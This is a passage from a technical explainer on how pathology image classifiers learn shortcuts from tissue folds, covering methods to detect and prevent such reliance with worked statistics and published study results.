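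| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folded cancer | 84% | 98% | 69% | 93% |
| Flat cancer | 84% | 46% | 84% | 84% |
| Folded benign | 84% | 46% | 69% | 69% |
| Flat benign | 84% | 98% | 84% | 84% |

Cancer slides without folds are the most informative group. Folds can't have corrupted these images, so low accuracy on them suggests a shortcut. Low accuracy on benign slides with folds could have any of the three causes.

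Flat cancers might also be harder to classify for other reasons. For example, many of them might be small biopsies with little tumor. Comparing slides of the same specimen type from the same hospital reduces this problem. In a comparison of this kind, Dawood and colleagues found that mutation predictions often became less accurate among similar patients. According to Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?*, they concluded that the models cannot yet replace molecular tests but might help decide which patients to test.

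The rarest groups limit how much a developer can learn. If a classifier is right on a share p of n slides, Wilson's method gives a 95 percent confidence interval of

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. Suppose the test set contains 50 flat cancers and the classifier gets 23 of them right, or 46 percent. The interval runs from 33 to 60 percent. For a classifier that gets 42 right, or 84 percent, it runs from 71 to 92 percent. Fifty slides are therefore enough to tell the fold shortcut in the table from a classifier that ignores folds.

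They are not enough for a subtle shortcut. These are the intervals when a classifier gets 80 percent of a group right:

| Slides in the group | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% |
| 400 | 76% to 84% |

When V is 0.2, the best rule for the training data correctly classifies 88.5 percent of cancer slides with folds and 78.7 percent of those without. A developer would need about 220 slides in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

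At the hospital with a V of 0.8, only 5 percent of slides are flat cancers, so a random test set would need about 1,000 slides to include 50 of them. A more typical test set of 200 would have about 10. Deliberately collecting flat cancers and folded benign slides is more efficient, as with the trap sets for skin images, which concentrated the conflicting cases in the test. If some patients contribute several slides, the number of patients matters more than the number of slides.

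Chance also makes the worst group look worse than it is. If a classifier's true accuracy is 84 percent in all four groups, with 50 slides in each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 79 percent. A small gap between the average and the worst group is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

A developer can miss a fold shortcut even when calculating AUROC separately for folded and flat slides. The shortcut raises every folded slide's score by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. The shortcut classifier in the example has an AUROC of 0.92 in each group, the same as a classifier that ignores folds. But its AUROC falls to 0.44 when the developer compares flat cancers with folded benign slides.

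### Reading the artifact from internal features

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a developer trains on a finished model's internal features to predict something other than the diagnosis, such as whether a slide has a fold. Training the probe does not change the model. Sildnes and colleagues built an open-source tool that uses probes to test whether a pathology model's features reveal which hospital made a slide. The tool can also run at intervals during training. They note that automatic quality control can find obvious defects, including folds, but some traces of the hospital show up only in a model's features.

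A successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the classifier uses it. Suppose a classifier has two internal features, the disease signal m and the fold indicator s, and computes the score

f = 2m + w·s

A probe can decode s perfectly whether the classifier relies heavily on folds (w = 2.197) or does not use them at all (w = 0).

Achara and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They trained one network to detect fluid around the lungs on 10,000 chest X-rays, all but 50 of which followed the same link between disease and sex. They trained a second network on balanced data, and it had much higher worst-group accuracy. Yet probe performance barely differed between the network with a strong shortcut and the one trained to avoid it. Probes identified the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.924 from the first network's features and 0.909 from the second's.

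Probing is even less informative about classifiers built on a pathology foundation model that developers leave unchanged. The model's patch features contain the same information about folds whether the final classifier learned from folded cancer slides or folded benign ones. The robustness index has the same limitation because it describes the foundation model's features, not how a later classifier uses them.

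A probe can also appear to detect folds when the features contain no direct information about them. If folds and cancer are correlated in the probe's training and test slides as they are at the hospital, the probe can predict "folded" whenever the tissue looks cancerous. In the fold example, this would be right 77 percent of the time. In the probe's slides, folds should therefore be equally common in both diagnoses. A failed probe doesn't show that the features lack the artifact, because they may contain it in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

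Developers also inspect features on two-dimensional maps that place similar images close together, but these maps can miss a shortcut. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues mapped their network's features and found that images of collapsed lungs were clearly separate from other images, while collapsed lungs with and without drains overlapped more. The network still did worse on collapsed lungs without drains.

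### Changing only the artifact

The strongest test compares two images that differ only in the artifact. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers on X-rays, and Winkler and colleagues photographed the same moles with and without ink. Each image serves as its own control, so the test needs fewer images than a comparison of groups and isn't affected if one group is harder to diagnose.

In the example, adding a fold raises the log-odds of cancer by 4.39, which multiplies the odds by 81. For a classifier that ignores folds, the change is zero. Log-odds are useful because a large effect can look small in probabilities. If the classifier gives a slide a 99.8 percent probability of cancer, removing a fold might lower it only to 83 percent. If the probability starts at 88 percent, the same change in log-odds would lower it to 8 percent.

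In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) measure reliance on an artifact with a "spurious score". They start with images that lack the artifact and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it. They then add the artifact, and the score is the share of these images that the model now assigns to that class. In their experiments, they considered a model reliant on the artifact if its score was above 0.85, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for every artifact and class.

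The shortcut classifier in the fold example would score about 0.56 on the hospital's flat slides. That is below their cutoff for reliance, even though its accuracy falls from 93.0 to 51.3 percent when the correlation reverses. Cutoffs that work for deliberately extreme models may therefore be too lenient for real ones.

### Removing and inserting patches

*Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called HIPPO. It removes patches from the bag used in multiple instance learning, or adds patches from another slide, and records how the prediction changes. HIPPO doesn't edit any pixels, and the altered bag is still a valid input because the number and order of patches can vary.

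In an earlier version of the study, Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo planted a shortcut by adding a blue square, imitating a pathologist's marker, to all 239 slides without cancer in a lymph node collection. A classifier trained on the altered slides classified similar test slides perfectly. Its attention weights, which many researchers use to see which regions a model relies on, were high on the tumors. But when they removed every tumor patch, the classifier still labeled all 49 cancer slides positive. It had apparently learned to label slides without a blue square as cancer.

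The arithmetic of these models explains how attention can mislead. If the final layer is linear, the score is

score = b + a₁(w·h₁) + a₂(w·h₂) + … + a_N(w·h_N)

where aᵢ and hᵢ are again the weight and features of patch i, w holds the final layer's weights and b is a constant. A patch can have a large aᵢ and still contribute nothing if w·hᵢ is zero, or count against the diagnosis if w·hᵢ is negative. A positive b can also make cancer the default answer, which only blue squares overturn. In a separate task, predicting survival from melanoma slides, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that the high-attention regions lowered the predicted risk in 30 of 67 high-risk slides.

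They also tested classifiers without planted shortcuts. The one built on the foundation model UNI had classified every test slide correctly. After they removed the tumor patches from the cancer slides, it correctly called only 73 percent of those slides negative. This rose to 88 percent when they also removed about a millimeter of tissue around each tumor. The classifier had learned to use tissue near tumors. This is not necessarily an artifact shortcut, because the cancer may have changed that tissue, but it can matter when tumors are small. When the researchers inserted one tumor patch, 128 micrometers wide, into each of 80 normal slides, the classifier missed it in 33. Classifiers built on three other foundation models found it every time, although all three had been less accurate on the original test.

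The same method could test for a fold shortcut. A developer could insert folded patches from a benign slide into flat cancer slides and see whether the cancer score rises. Added patches also take attention away from the existing ones and carry the stain of their own slide, so the developer should insert the same number of flat patches from the same donor slide as a control.

Inserting folds is more informative than only removing them. A classifier may treat the absence of a fold as evidence of benign tissue, and removal cannot test for this on a flat cancer slide because there is no folded patch to remove. If the cancer score clearly rises after insertion, the classifier may have learned a correlation between folds and cancer, or it may simply mistake folded tissue for tumor. The experiment with three training sets would distinguish these explanations.

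### Artificial folds and recut tissue

Moving patches does not put a fold into the tissue being diagnosed. A developer could draw one there, but the test may then produce a false alarm or miss a real reliance on folds. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues warn that covering tissue with gray boxes can make a model behave erratically, because its training images contained no such boxes. The edge of a pasted fold could have the same effect, producing a false alarm. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also note that nobody has proved that AI-generated slide images are realistic enough for this kind of test in clinical use.

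A crudely drawn fold can also give false reassurance if the classifier doesn't respond to it as it would to a real one. The drawn stripe has to be as dark as a real fold. If one layer of tissue lets through 70 percent of the green light, two layers let through about 49 percent. Even with the right darkness, a stripe drawn on a sharp image lacks a real fold's overlapping nuclei and blur.

Neighboring slices of real tissue avoid most of these problems. A technician can start with a slide that already has a fold, rather than folding one on purpose, and mount a neighboring slice from the same block flat. The technician can also rescan the folded slide with the focus points on flat tissue. Comparing the two scans of the folded slide shows how much of the effect comes from blur, since the fold is in both.

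In this version the fold is not randomly assigned to a slice, so the test also needs pairs in which both slices are flat. Suppose that across 40 folded-and-flat pairs, the predicted probability of cancer is on average 0.12 higher on the folded slice, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in the differences, and that the flat pairs show no average difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of folding is then about 0.06 to 0.18. Small tumors need particular care because a tumor may be present in one slice and absent from the next.

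### Heatmaps of whole slides

Heatmaps color each patch of a slide by how much it matters to the prediction. *Beyond Attention Heatmaps* (Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways to make them across all 60 combinations of ten datasets, two foundation models and three designs for merging patches.

Their test, called patch flipping, doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. They rank a slide's patches by heatmap score, divide them into 100 groups and remove the groups one after another. If the heatmap is accurate, the prediction should fall quickly when they remove the highest-scoring patches first, and slowly when they start with the lowest-scoring ones. The quality measure is

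SRG = average prediction (lowest first) − average prediction (highest first)

If these averages are 0.8 and 0.3, the SRG is 0.5. A random heatmap should score about 0.

The researchers then ranked the six methods and a random heatmap on every slide, with 1 as the best rank and 7 as the worst. Three methods did clearly better than the rest:

| Method | How it scores a patch | Average rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
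| Single | Gives the model that patch alone | 1.8 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Traces the output back through the network | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a neutral input to the real one | 2.8 |

Attention and two simpler gradient-based methods had average ranks between 4.4 and 5.9. Attention was often no better than random, though it was more competitive in classification than in predicting survival or continuous measurements. Layer-wise relevance propagation worked best for transformers, and Single worked best for the other two model designs.

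A good heatmap can help reveal when a model relies on a suspicious feature. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues examined a model that predicts human papillomavirus (HPV) infection from slides of head and neck tumors. They identified the patches of infected slides that were most important to the model's predictions, counted the cells of each type in those patches, and grouped slides with similar counts. In one group, many of the cells in these patches were immune cells outside the tumor, and every slide came from the tonsil. The model may have recognized the tonsil, where HPV-related tumors often grow, rather than the infection.

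Even an accurate heatmap shows only which patches matter, not which of their features do. If a patch contains both a tumor and a fold, its score does not show which one the classifier used. Heatmap methods also measure each patch's own contribution and can miss effects that depend on combinations of patches. A shortcut based on the absence of an artifact is especially hard to see because there is no patch to highlight.

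### Locating a known shortcut with OSCAR

Heatmaps usually describe one image at a time. To look for a pattern across a whole test set, Achara and colleagues used a method called OSCAR in their study of sex as a shortcut. It uses three networks: the classifier under test, one that predicts sex, and one trained on balanced data for the same diagnostic task as the classifier.

OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their importance to each network. It then takes each region's median rank across all images. If the tested classifier uses sex as a shortcut, its ranking should resemble that of the sex network more than the diagnosis alone would explain. A partial correlation measures this extra resemblance:

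r = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √( (1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²) )

T is the tested classifier, S is the sex network and B is the balanced network. If r_TS is 0.8 and the other two correlations are 0.5, the partial correlation r is 0.73, so the balanced network explains little of the resemblance between T and S.

When the training data was strongly biased, the partial correlation ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 on chest X-rays and was 0.89 on brain scans. OSCAR also maps the regions that contribute most to the correlation. On chest X-rays, these regions were widely spread, perhaps because breast tissue casts a broad shadow.

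OSCAR requires images in which a given region always shows roughly the same anatomy. Chest X-rays meet this requirement, but tissue on a slide has no standard position, and a fold can cross any part of it. OSCAR would therefore need major changes to find a fold shortcut. It also requires labels for the suspected feature, so it can't discover a shortcut that nobody has thought of.

### When nobody knows which artifact to look for

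The evidence for explanation methods is weakest when a developer has no particular artifact in mind, which is also when they are most attractive. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. They then tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, measures of reliance on concepts chosen in advance, and rankings of the most influential training images.

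Heatmaps and the concept method could confirm that a model relied on a visible artifact, such as the tag, if the researchers already knew to look for it. None of the methods reliably revealed an unknown artifact, and blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew to look for it. This is a concern for folds, which can blur nearby tissue. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag in models that didn't rely on it.

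Explanations didn't help people much either. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 for "definitely not" to 5 for "definitely." Participants who didn't know about the artifact gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. Among participants who did know, only those using the concept method rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

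Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) reached a more favorable conclusion in *Right for the Wrong Reason*. They trained networks to detect an enlarged heart on X-rays after adding a tag, bright lines or a dark obstruction to between 0 and 100 percent of the positive images. The test images had the same artifacts in the same proportions, so the AUROC rose as the networks relied more on the artifacts.

Of six explanation methods, SHAP and Attri-Net did best at highlighting the artifacts. SHAP estimates how much each part of an image contributes to the prediction, and Attri-Net is a classifier designed to produce its own explanations. SHAP was very good at finding tags but struggled with the bright lines. Two gradient-based methods did poorly, and one of them gave similar results whether or not the network relied on the artifact.

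The two studies are compatible. Sun and colleagues knew where each artifact was and measured how much of it fell within the most important 10 percent of pixels. They did not test whether a person would notice an unexpected artifact on a heatmap. Their measure would also need adjusting for large folds, because if a fold fills 30 percent of a patch, the top 10 percent of pixels can cover at most a third of it.

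*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It compares explanations from models with and without a shortcut and finds that the explanations often differ substantially, but in ways people can't see. Software might detect these differences, but it would need a comparable model without the shortcut.

Explanations can still suggest what to test. One classifier that Kaczmarzyk and colleagues examined missed a tumor in a lymph node, and its attention was concentrated on fat. When they removed the fat patches, the classifier found the tumor. They then added the same fat to the other cancer slides and tested classifiers built on five foundation models. The fat turned 11 of 209 correct detections into misses, so it could cause errors in other slides but rarely did.

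## How to prevent artifact shortcuts, and how well it works

The surest way to prevent a fold shortcut is to make folds equally common in every diagnosis before training, because folds then do little to help a classifier predict the diagnosis. Laboratories can recut folded slides, and developers can select slides more evenly or give more weight to rare combinations of fold and diagnosis. Other methods change the training to penalize reliance on an artifact. Several have worked well in trials on scanners, center signatures or the amount of tissue in a patch, but nobody appears to have tested whether any of them prevents a fold shortcut.

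### Recutting slides

Cutting a new slice is the only remedy that replaces tissue hidden by a fold. *SlideInspect* (Scotto, Patti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that advises laboratories when to do this. The program outlines folds, blurred areas and mounting defects such as air bubbles, then recommends leaving the slide alone, rescanning it, remounting the cover glass or cutting a new slice. Its advice matched a pathologist's on 92.8 percent of 97 test slides. It recommends a new slice only for severe damage, mainly large folds, and 112 of the 441 slides in the full test set fell into this category. Scotto and colleagues did not test whether following the advice makes diagnostic classifiers more accurate.

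Rescanning can fix the blur around a fold. Bautista and Yagi designed their color rule for the scanner's quick low-resolution picture, so that the scanner could avoid placing focus points on folded tissue. This reduces the blur, but the fold remains visible and a classifier can still use it as a shortcut.

Recutting can also create a correlation between folds and diagnosis. Suppose 100 of 500 cancer slides and 100 of 500 benign slides have folds. The cancer slides come mostly from operations, which leave plenty of tissue in the block to recut, while the benign slides come mostly from small biopsies. The laboratory replaces 90 of the folded cancer slides but only 40 of the folded benign ones. Folds now appear on 2 percent of cancer slides and 12 percent of benign slides. Cramér's V has risen from 0 to 0.20, and 60 of the 70 remaining folded slides are benign.

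The technicians in this example treated every diagnosis alike, so a recutting rule that ignores the diagnosis is not enough, and the developer has to count folds again after recutting. Discarding 50 of the 60 folded benign slides at random would leave folds on about 2 percent of slides in each group. The laboratory should also keep the same recutting policy once the classifier is in use, because a classifier that treats flat tissue as benign becomes more dangerous when every slide is flat.

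### Programs that find folds

Developers who can't recut old slides can look for the folds with software. Published tests of such programs measure different things:

| Program | Test images | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Color rule, Bautista and Yagi | 28 slides | Average overlap with hand-marked folds of 0.37 (range 0.06 to 0.78) |
| GrandQC, Weng and colleagues | 318 slides with deliberately made artifacts | Dice score of 0.92 to 0.94 for artifact-free tissue |
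| One network per artifact, Kanwal and colleagues | Slides not used in training | 97.9% sensitivity for five artifacts together |
| SlideInspect, Scotto and colleagues | 441 slides, some from new hospitals | Dice score of 0.81 for all artifacts together |
| Fold outlines, Koparir and colleagues | 185 folded images from the same laboratory | Dice score of 0.76 for folds |
| Folded or clean, Koparir and colleagues | 9,364 image tiles from GrandQC's test set | 89.6% accuracy for folds |

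Only the first row and the last two give results for folds alone. The score in the first row is the area that both the program and the person marked, divided by the total area that either marked. This measure is stricter than the Dice score, and a value of 0.37 is equivalent to a Dice score of about 0.54.

The newer programs are probably better than the color rule, though nobody has compared all of them on the same folds. Kanwal and colleagues note that color-based methods can do much worse on slides from laboratories with a different stain, while neural networks can also learn texture and shape. The color rule's low scores somewhat understate its accuracy, because some of its apparent errors were small folds that the people marking the slides had missed.

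Koparir and colleagues' tests on GrandQC's tiles show how much the choice of network matters. The most accurate network they tested found 79.7 percent of the folded tiles and wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of the clean ones. If 3 percent of a slide's tiles were folded, about five in six of the tiles it flagged would be folded. Another network found 91.7 percent of the folded tiles, but discarding every tile it flagged would also remove 42 percent of the clean ones.

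Errors can also depend on the kind of tissue. Koparir and colleagues' network flagged 115 of 152 clean images of the small intestine, apparently because it misclassified the densely packed projections of the intestinal lining as folds. A tumor that destroys those projections might trigger fewer false alarms. The network would then report more folds on normal tissue than on cancer, even if real folds were equally common in both.

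### Why masking can leave the shortcut in place

Once a program has found the folds, the developer can mask them by painting over them or leaving out the patches that contain them. Masking stopped the false tumor calls in tests by Weng and colleagues, and it improved two programs' tumor outlines in artificially blurred images. It helps with corruption because the classifier no longer processes the damaged tissue, but it doesn't necessarily remove a shortcut.

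Suppose the developer paints every fold gray in slides from the example hospital, where V is 0.8. Gray stripes then appear on 90 percent of cancer slides and 10 percent of benign ones, so V is still 0.8 and the rule "gray stripe means cancer" is as accurate as "fold means cancer" was. The new rule may be even easier to learn, since every stripe is the same color.

Painting the fold white to match empty glass leaves a hole whose long, narrow shape can reveal the fold. The amount of tissue left in the patch is another clue, and Asaad and colleagues found signs that a network can use tissue area as a shortcut. Leaving out whole patches is safer in multiple instance learning, because the weighted sum does not directly indicate how many patches the slide had. But the fold's dark edge or the blur around it may remain in neighboring patches.

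Decoy masks would make the fold-shaped gaps left by masking less able to predict the diagnosis. The developer could copy the outlines of real folds onto random places on flat slides and mask the tissue inside them, so that every slide has such a gap. This removes some good tissue, and it works only if the detection program finds nearly all the folds. Weng and colleagues report that GrandQC sometimes misses very small folds and suggest that these may not affect later analysis. That is reasonable if the concern is that folds corrupt the image, but a small fold that remains visible could still be a clue to the label.

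A color rule that mistakes dark nuclei for folds may remove more tissue from tumors than from benign areas. The classifier would then lose signs of disease and could use the size of the mask to predict the diagnosis.

### Balancing and reweighting the groups

Developers can also leave the folds visible and change how much each slide counts. To give all four groups at the example hospital the same total weight, the developer gives each slide the weight

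w = N / (4 · n)

where N is the total number of slides and n is the number in the slide's group:

| Group | Slides | Weight per slide | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Folded cancer | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |
| Flat cancer | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Folded benign | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| Flat benign | 450 | 0.56 | 250 |

Each slide in a rare group now counts nine times as much as one in a common group. Slides with folds make up half of the weight in each diagnosis, so V is 0 in the weighted data and the best rule ignores folds. At the original hospital, that rule is 8.9 points less accurate than the best rule for the unweighted data, but it is 32.8 points more accurate after a reversal.

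The price is that the result depends heavily on a few slides. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted slides that would give an average with the same variance:

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (900 · 0.556² + 100 · 5²) ≈ 360

The 1,000 slides are therefore equivalent to about 360, and the variance is 2.8 times as large as before. Discarding slides until each group has 50 would leave only 200. Collecting 400 more slides for each rare group would be better than reweighting or discarding, but each of these groups makes up only 5 percent of the hospital's slides, so the developer would have to search through about 8,000 new ones. With a V of 0.2, reweighting would still leave the equivalent of 960 slides.

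Reweighting also requires an accurate record of which slides have folds. Suppose a program misses 10 percent of folded slides and makes no false alarms. It then records 45 folded cancers as flat, almost half of all the cancers recorded as flat. After reweighting, slides with real folds carry 74 percent of the weight among cancers and 51 percent among benign slides, so V is still about 0.24. Reweighting magnifies these few errors because they fall in the small group of cancers recorded as flat.

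Reweighting can fail with large networks even if the record is perfect. Once a network has memorized all 50 flat cancers, its loss on them is close to zero, so multiplying that loss by five changes little. This may be why extra weight did not fix the largest models of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues.

### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

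minimize over θ: max over g of (1/n_g) · Σ loss(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ), summed over the slides i in group g

Here θ is the network's weights and n_g is the number of slides in group g. Suppose the loss is 0.1 on folded cancers and flat benign slides, 0.9 on flat cancers and 0.8 on folded benign slides. The ordinary average is 0.175, because 900 of the 1,000 slides have a low loss. The group DRO loss is 0.9, and training can lower it only by improving performance on flat cancers. In practice, the procedure gradually gives more weight to the groups with the highest loss, so a group's weight depends on how well the network performs on it instead of how many slides it contains.

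Group DRO needs to know which group each slide belongs to. It also stops helping if the network memorizes the training slides, because the network then does well on every group in training. To prevent this, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues combined group DRO with strong limits on the weights or stopped training early. Group DRO also focuses on the groups that do badly regardless of the reason. If a fold hides the tissue completely, it will keep concentrating on those slides even though no training could fix them, perhaps making the network less accurate on the others.

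Asaad and colleagues used a different method, GERNE, to counteract the correlation between tumor and tissue area. Before each update, GERNE draws one batch of patches with the usual correlation and another with a weaker one. It calculates the gradient of the loss for each batch, g_b and g_lb, and then extrapolates:

g = g_lb + β · (g_lb − g_b)

In the fold example, the pull toward using the fold at the start of training is 0.4 in a batch where fold and label agree on 90 percent of slides, and 0.2 in a batch where they agree on 70 percent. With β = 1, the combined pull is 0.2 + (0.2 − 0.4) = 0, so the update doesn't make the network rely on the fold more or less. A larger β pushes the network away from using it.

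GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 percentage points over ordinary training but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.3 points. In both cases, the version with the best worst-group accuracy was selected. The gain is useful because patches with little tumor include the tumor's edge, which matters to a surgeon deciding what to remove. But accuracy on the worst group was still at least 10 points below the average, and the result concerns tissue area rather than folds. As Asaad and colleagues used it, the method also required a yes-or-no artifact label, so they had to choose a cutoff for a continuous feature.

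### Training without artifact labels

Some methods try to find slides whose label conflicts with the shortcut, without a record of which slides have the artifact. In a simple one, Just Train Twice, the developer trains one network normally, then trains a second with extra weight on the training slides the first got wrong. The idea is that a network that uses the shortcut should make most of its errors on the conflicting slides.

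This works best if the first network relies heavily on the shortcut. At the hospital with a V of 0.8, a network that used only folds would misclassify exactly the 100 conflicting slides. A network that used the best rule for the training data would make about 70 errors, only 54 of them on conflicting slides. With a V of 0.2, the best rule would make about 154 errors, 85 of them on conflicting slides. That is 55 percent, not much more than their 40 percent share of the data. The second training run would then mostly emphasize difficult slides, including any with wrong labels.

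These methods still need some artifact labels. A developer has to decide how much extra weight to give and when to stop training, and checking worst-group accuracy on even a small set of labeled slides makes those decisions much more reliable.

### Removing artifact information from the features

Adversarial removal tries to stop a classifier's internal features from revealing the artifact. A second network tries to identify the medical center from the features, while the main network learns to diagnose the slide and make the second network fail:

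loss of the main network = diagnosis loss − λ · center-identification loss

The number λ sets the weight given to hiding the center in the main network's training. Replacing the center label with "folded or flat" would adapt the method to target fold shortcuts.

The main objection is that removing the artifact can also remove information about the disease, and must do so if the two are correlated. Suppose the method succeeds completely, so that the classifier calls the same share of folded and flat slides cancer. At the example hospital, 90 percent of folded slides and 10 percent of flat ones show cancer. If the classifier calls half of each group cancer, it must be wrong on at least 40 percent of each, and no other share gives fewer errors overall. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 60 percent, however clear the signs of disease are. With a V of 0.2, the limit is 90 percent.

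A correct diagnosis reveals a lot about whether the slide has a fold. Developers can avoid this problem by balancing the groups first or by training the second network separately within each diagnosis. The main network then has to make folded cancers look like flat cancers, but it doesn't have to make them look benign. A correlation between hospital and diagnosis probably caused a similar problem for ComBat.

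As with a failed probe, the second network's failure doesn't guarantee that the artifact is gone, and the diagnostic layers may still be able to detect it.

### Adding folds to the training images

Augmentation means altering training images in ways that should not change the correct answer. A developer could add artificial folds to images of flat slides so that folds appear with both diagnoses in the training data. Training on images with pasted artifacts made the tumor-outlining program of Parreño Centeno and colleagues more accurate on damaged images, but that test did not involve a shortcut.

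Adding folds at random removes only part of the correlation. If the developer adds a fold to half of the flat slides at the example hospital, folds appear on 95 percent of cancer slides and 55 percent of benign ones, and V falls from 0.8 to 0.46. To bring V to zero, the developer could add folds to eight of every nine flat benign slides and to none of the flat cancer slides, but this requires a record of which slides are folded.

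Most folds on benign slides would then be artificial, while all those on cancer slides would be real. A network that can tell artificial folds from real ones could keep using the shortcut. Adding artificial folds to some cancer slides too would make artificial folds a less reliable sign of benign tissue, but real folds would still be associated with cancer. How well augmentation works therefore depends on how realistic the artificial folds are, and nobody appears to have tested whether current methods make them realistic enough to prevent the shortcut.

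### Robustness losses for foundation models

The largest recent trial, reported in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues, 2026), concerns differences between scanners and laboratories. It used 27,042 scans from 6,155 patients and eight pathology foundation models. The researchers left the foundation models unchanged and trained networks on top of them to predict survival in colorectal cancer and lymph node spread in early colorectal cancer.

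The method trains on two scans of each slide, made by different scanners, and adds two terms to the usual loss. One term pulls together the features of the same piece of tissue in the two scans and pushes apart the features of different patients. The other penalizes the squared difference between the predictions for the two scans. After training, the classifier needs only one scan.

They tested the survival models on about 3,000 patients from a clinical trial. For most patients, they had images of one tumor slice from five scanners in Norway and an image of another slice from the same tumor, prepared in the United Kingdom. Without the extra terms, models built on six of the foundation models put different images of the same patient in the same risk class 90 to 93 percent of the time. With the terms, agreement rose above 95 percent. Models built on the other two, Hibou-L and Phikon-v2, improved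 from about 80 and 86 percent but stayed below 95 percent.

The extra terms did not make survival predictions less accurate, and they improved the lymph node predictions, raising the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.73 with Virchow2. This suggests that the networks had been using scanner traces that interfered with the biological signal. Both tasks involved one type of cancer, though, and making a second scan of every training slide is expensive. Developers would also have to tune the weight of the extra terms for each task and foundation model, because the best values ranged from 7.5 to 150.

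The trial measured consistency and did not deliberately correlate the scanner with the outcome. In the survival task, every training slide had gone through both scanners, so the scanner could not predict survival. The results are therefore strong evidence that the method makes a classifier less sensitive to scanners, but only indirect evidence that it prevents a shortcut.

They provide even less evidence about folds. A fold on the glass appears in both scans of the slide, so a network can rely on it and still give the same prediction for each. The term that pushes patients apart might even encourage this, because a fold helps distinguish one patient's tissue from another's. To discourage reliance on folds, developers would need pairs of neighboring slices, one folded and one flat.

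### Adapters and fine-tuning

An adapter is a small trainable network that modifies the features of an unchanged foundation model. Henriksen and colleagues describe an adapter method by Carloni and colleagues (2025) that trains a few layers to produce similar features for the same tissue on different scanners. In a test on 3,405 lung cancer slides, it improved robustness by 21 percent with two scans per slide and 34 percent with six. Henriksen and colleagues argue that matching the features is not enough because later layers can amplify small remaining differences, so they also compare the final predictions. Their own gains were much larger, but the two trials used different tasks and data.

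Fine-tuning changes the foundation model itself. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to ten foundation models. The average robustness index on the PathoROB benchmark rose from 0.72 to 0.87, out of a possible 1. Every model improved, but not equally. Phikon-v2 rose from 0.47 to 0.81, while the older Phikon reached only 0.63.

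Before fine-tuning, automatically grouping lymph node patches from five Dutch centers by their Phikon-v2 features produced groups that matched the centers moderately well and had no relation to whether a patch showed cancer. After fine-tuning, which used no data from these centers, the groups matched the diagnosis fairly well and had almost no relation to the center.

Filiot and colleagues also report a 43 percent improvement in general performance, but that figure is based on the models' rankings. The average score across 63 slide-level tasks rose only from 54.9 to 56.6 percent. This is still encouraging, because removing center signatures could easily have made the models worse at other tasks.

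The fine-tuning trial examined only center signatures, so folds probably need separate attention. It also measured how the features are arranged and did not test whether a classifier trained on correlated data would avoid using the center. Koparir and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the unchanged features of UNI, a major foundation model, and it separated folded from clean images with 98.6 percent accuracy. UNI's features therefore contain clear information about folds that a diagnostic classifier could use.

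### Whether robustness removes signs of disease

The objection to adversarial removal also applies to these methods, and some evidence supports it. When Henriksen and colleagues gave their robustness terms too much weight, predictions became more consistent but less accurate. A classifier can be perfectly consistent and still useless if it gives every patient the same score. Fine-tuning also made a few results worse. For UNI2-h, for example, the AUROC for predicting HER2 status (a marker that guides breast cancer treatment) fell from 0.67 to 0.64, though a change that small may be due to chance.

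Filiot and colleagues reply that scanner and stain information is mostly noise, so removing it makes the biological information easier to use. The average results in both trials support this. Paired scans are also a good safeguard because both show the same tissue, so a difference between them can't be a difference in disease. This avoids the problem that limits accuracy to 60 percent in the fold example.

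The safeguard is incomplete. If one scanner shows fine detail that another blurs, a network trained to treat both scans alike may learn to ignore that detail, even if it is useful for diagnosis. The risk would be greater with pairs of folded and flat slices. When a fold covers the only tumor in a slice, requiring the same prediction for both slices would train the network to disregard visible tumor or to guess at tumor hidden by the fold. Developers should use only pairs in which the important tissue is visible in both slices.

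### Referring folded slides to a pathologist

A classifier can also abstain, meaning it declines to give an answer. Weng and colleagues suggest that a pathologist review slides with large artifacts, which is a sensible response to corruption. Suppose half of the slides have folds, and a classifier is right on 69 percent of those and 84 percent of the flat ones. If it referred every folded slide to a pathologist, its accuracy on the slides it handles would rise from about 77 to 84 percent.

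Abstention helps much less against a shortcut. If the example hospital referred all its folded slides, the classifier would still handle 50 flat cancers and 450 flat benign slides. It would treat the lack of a fold as evidence against cancer and miss about 27 of the 50 cancers. But its accuracy on these 500 slides would be 93 percent, so the developer might think abstention had worked.

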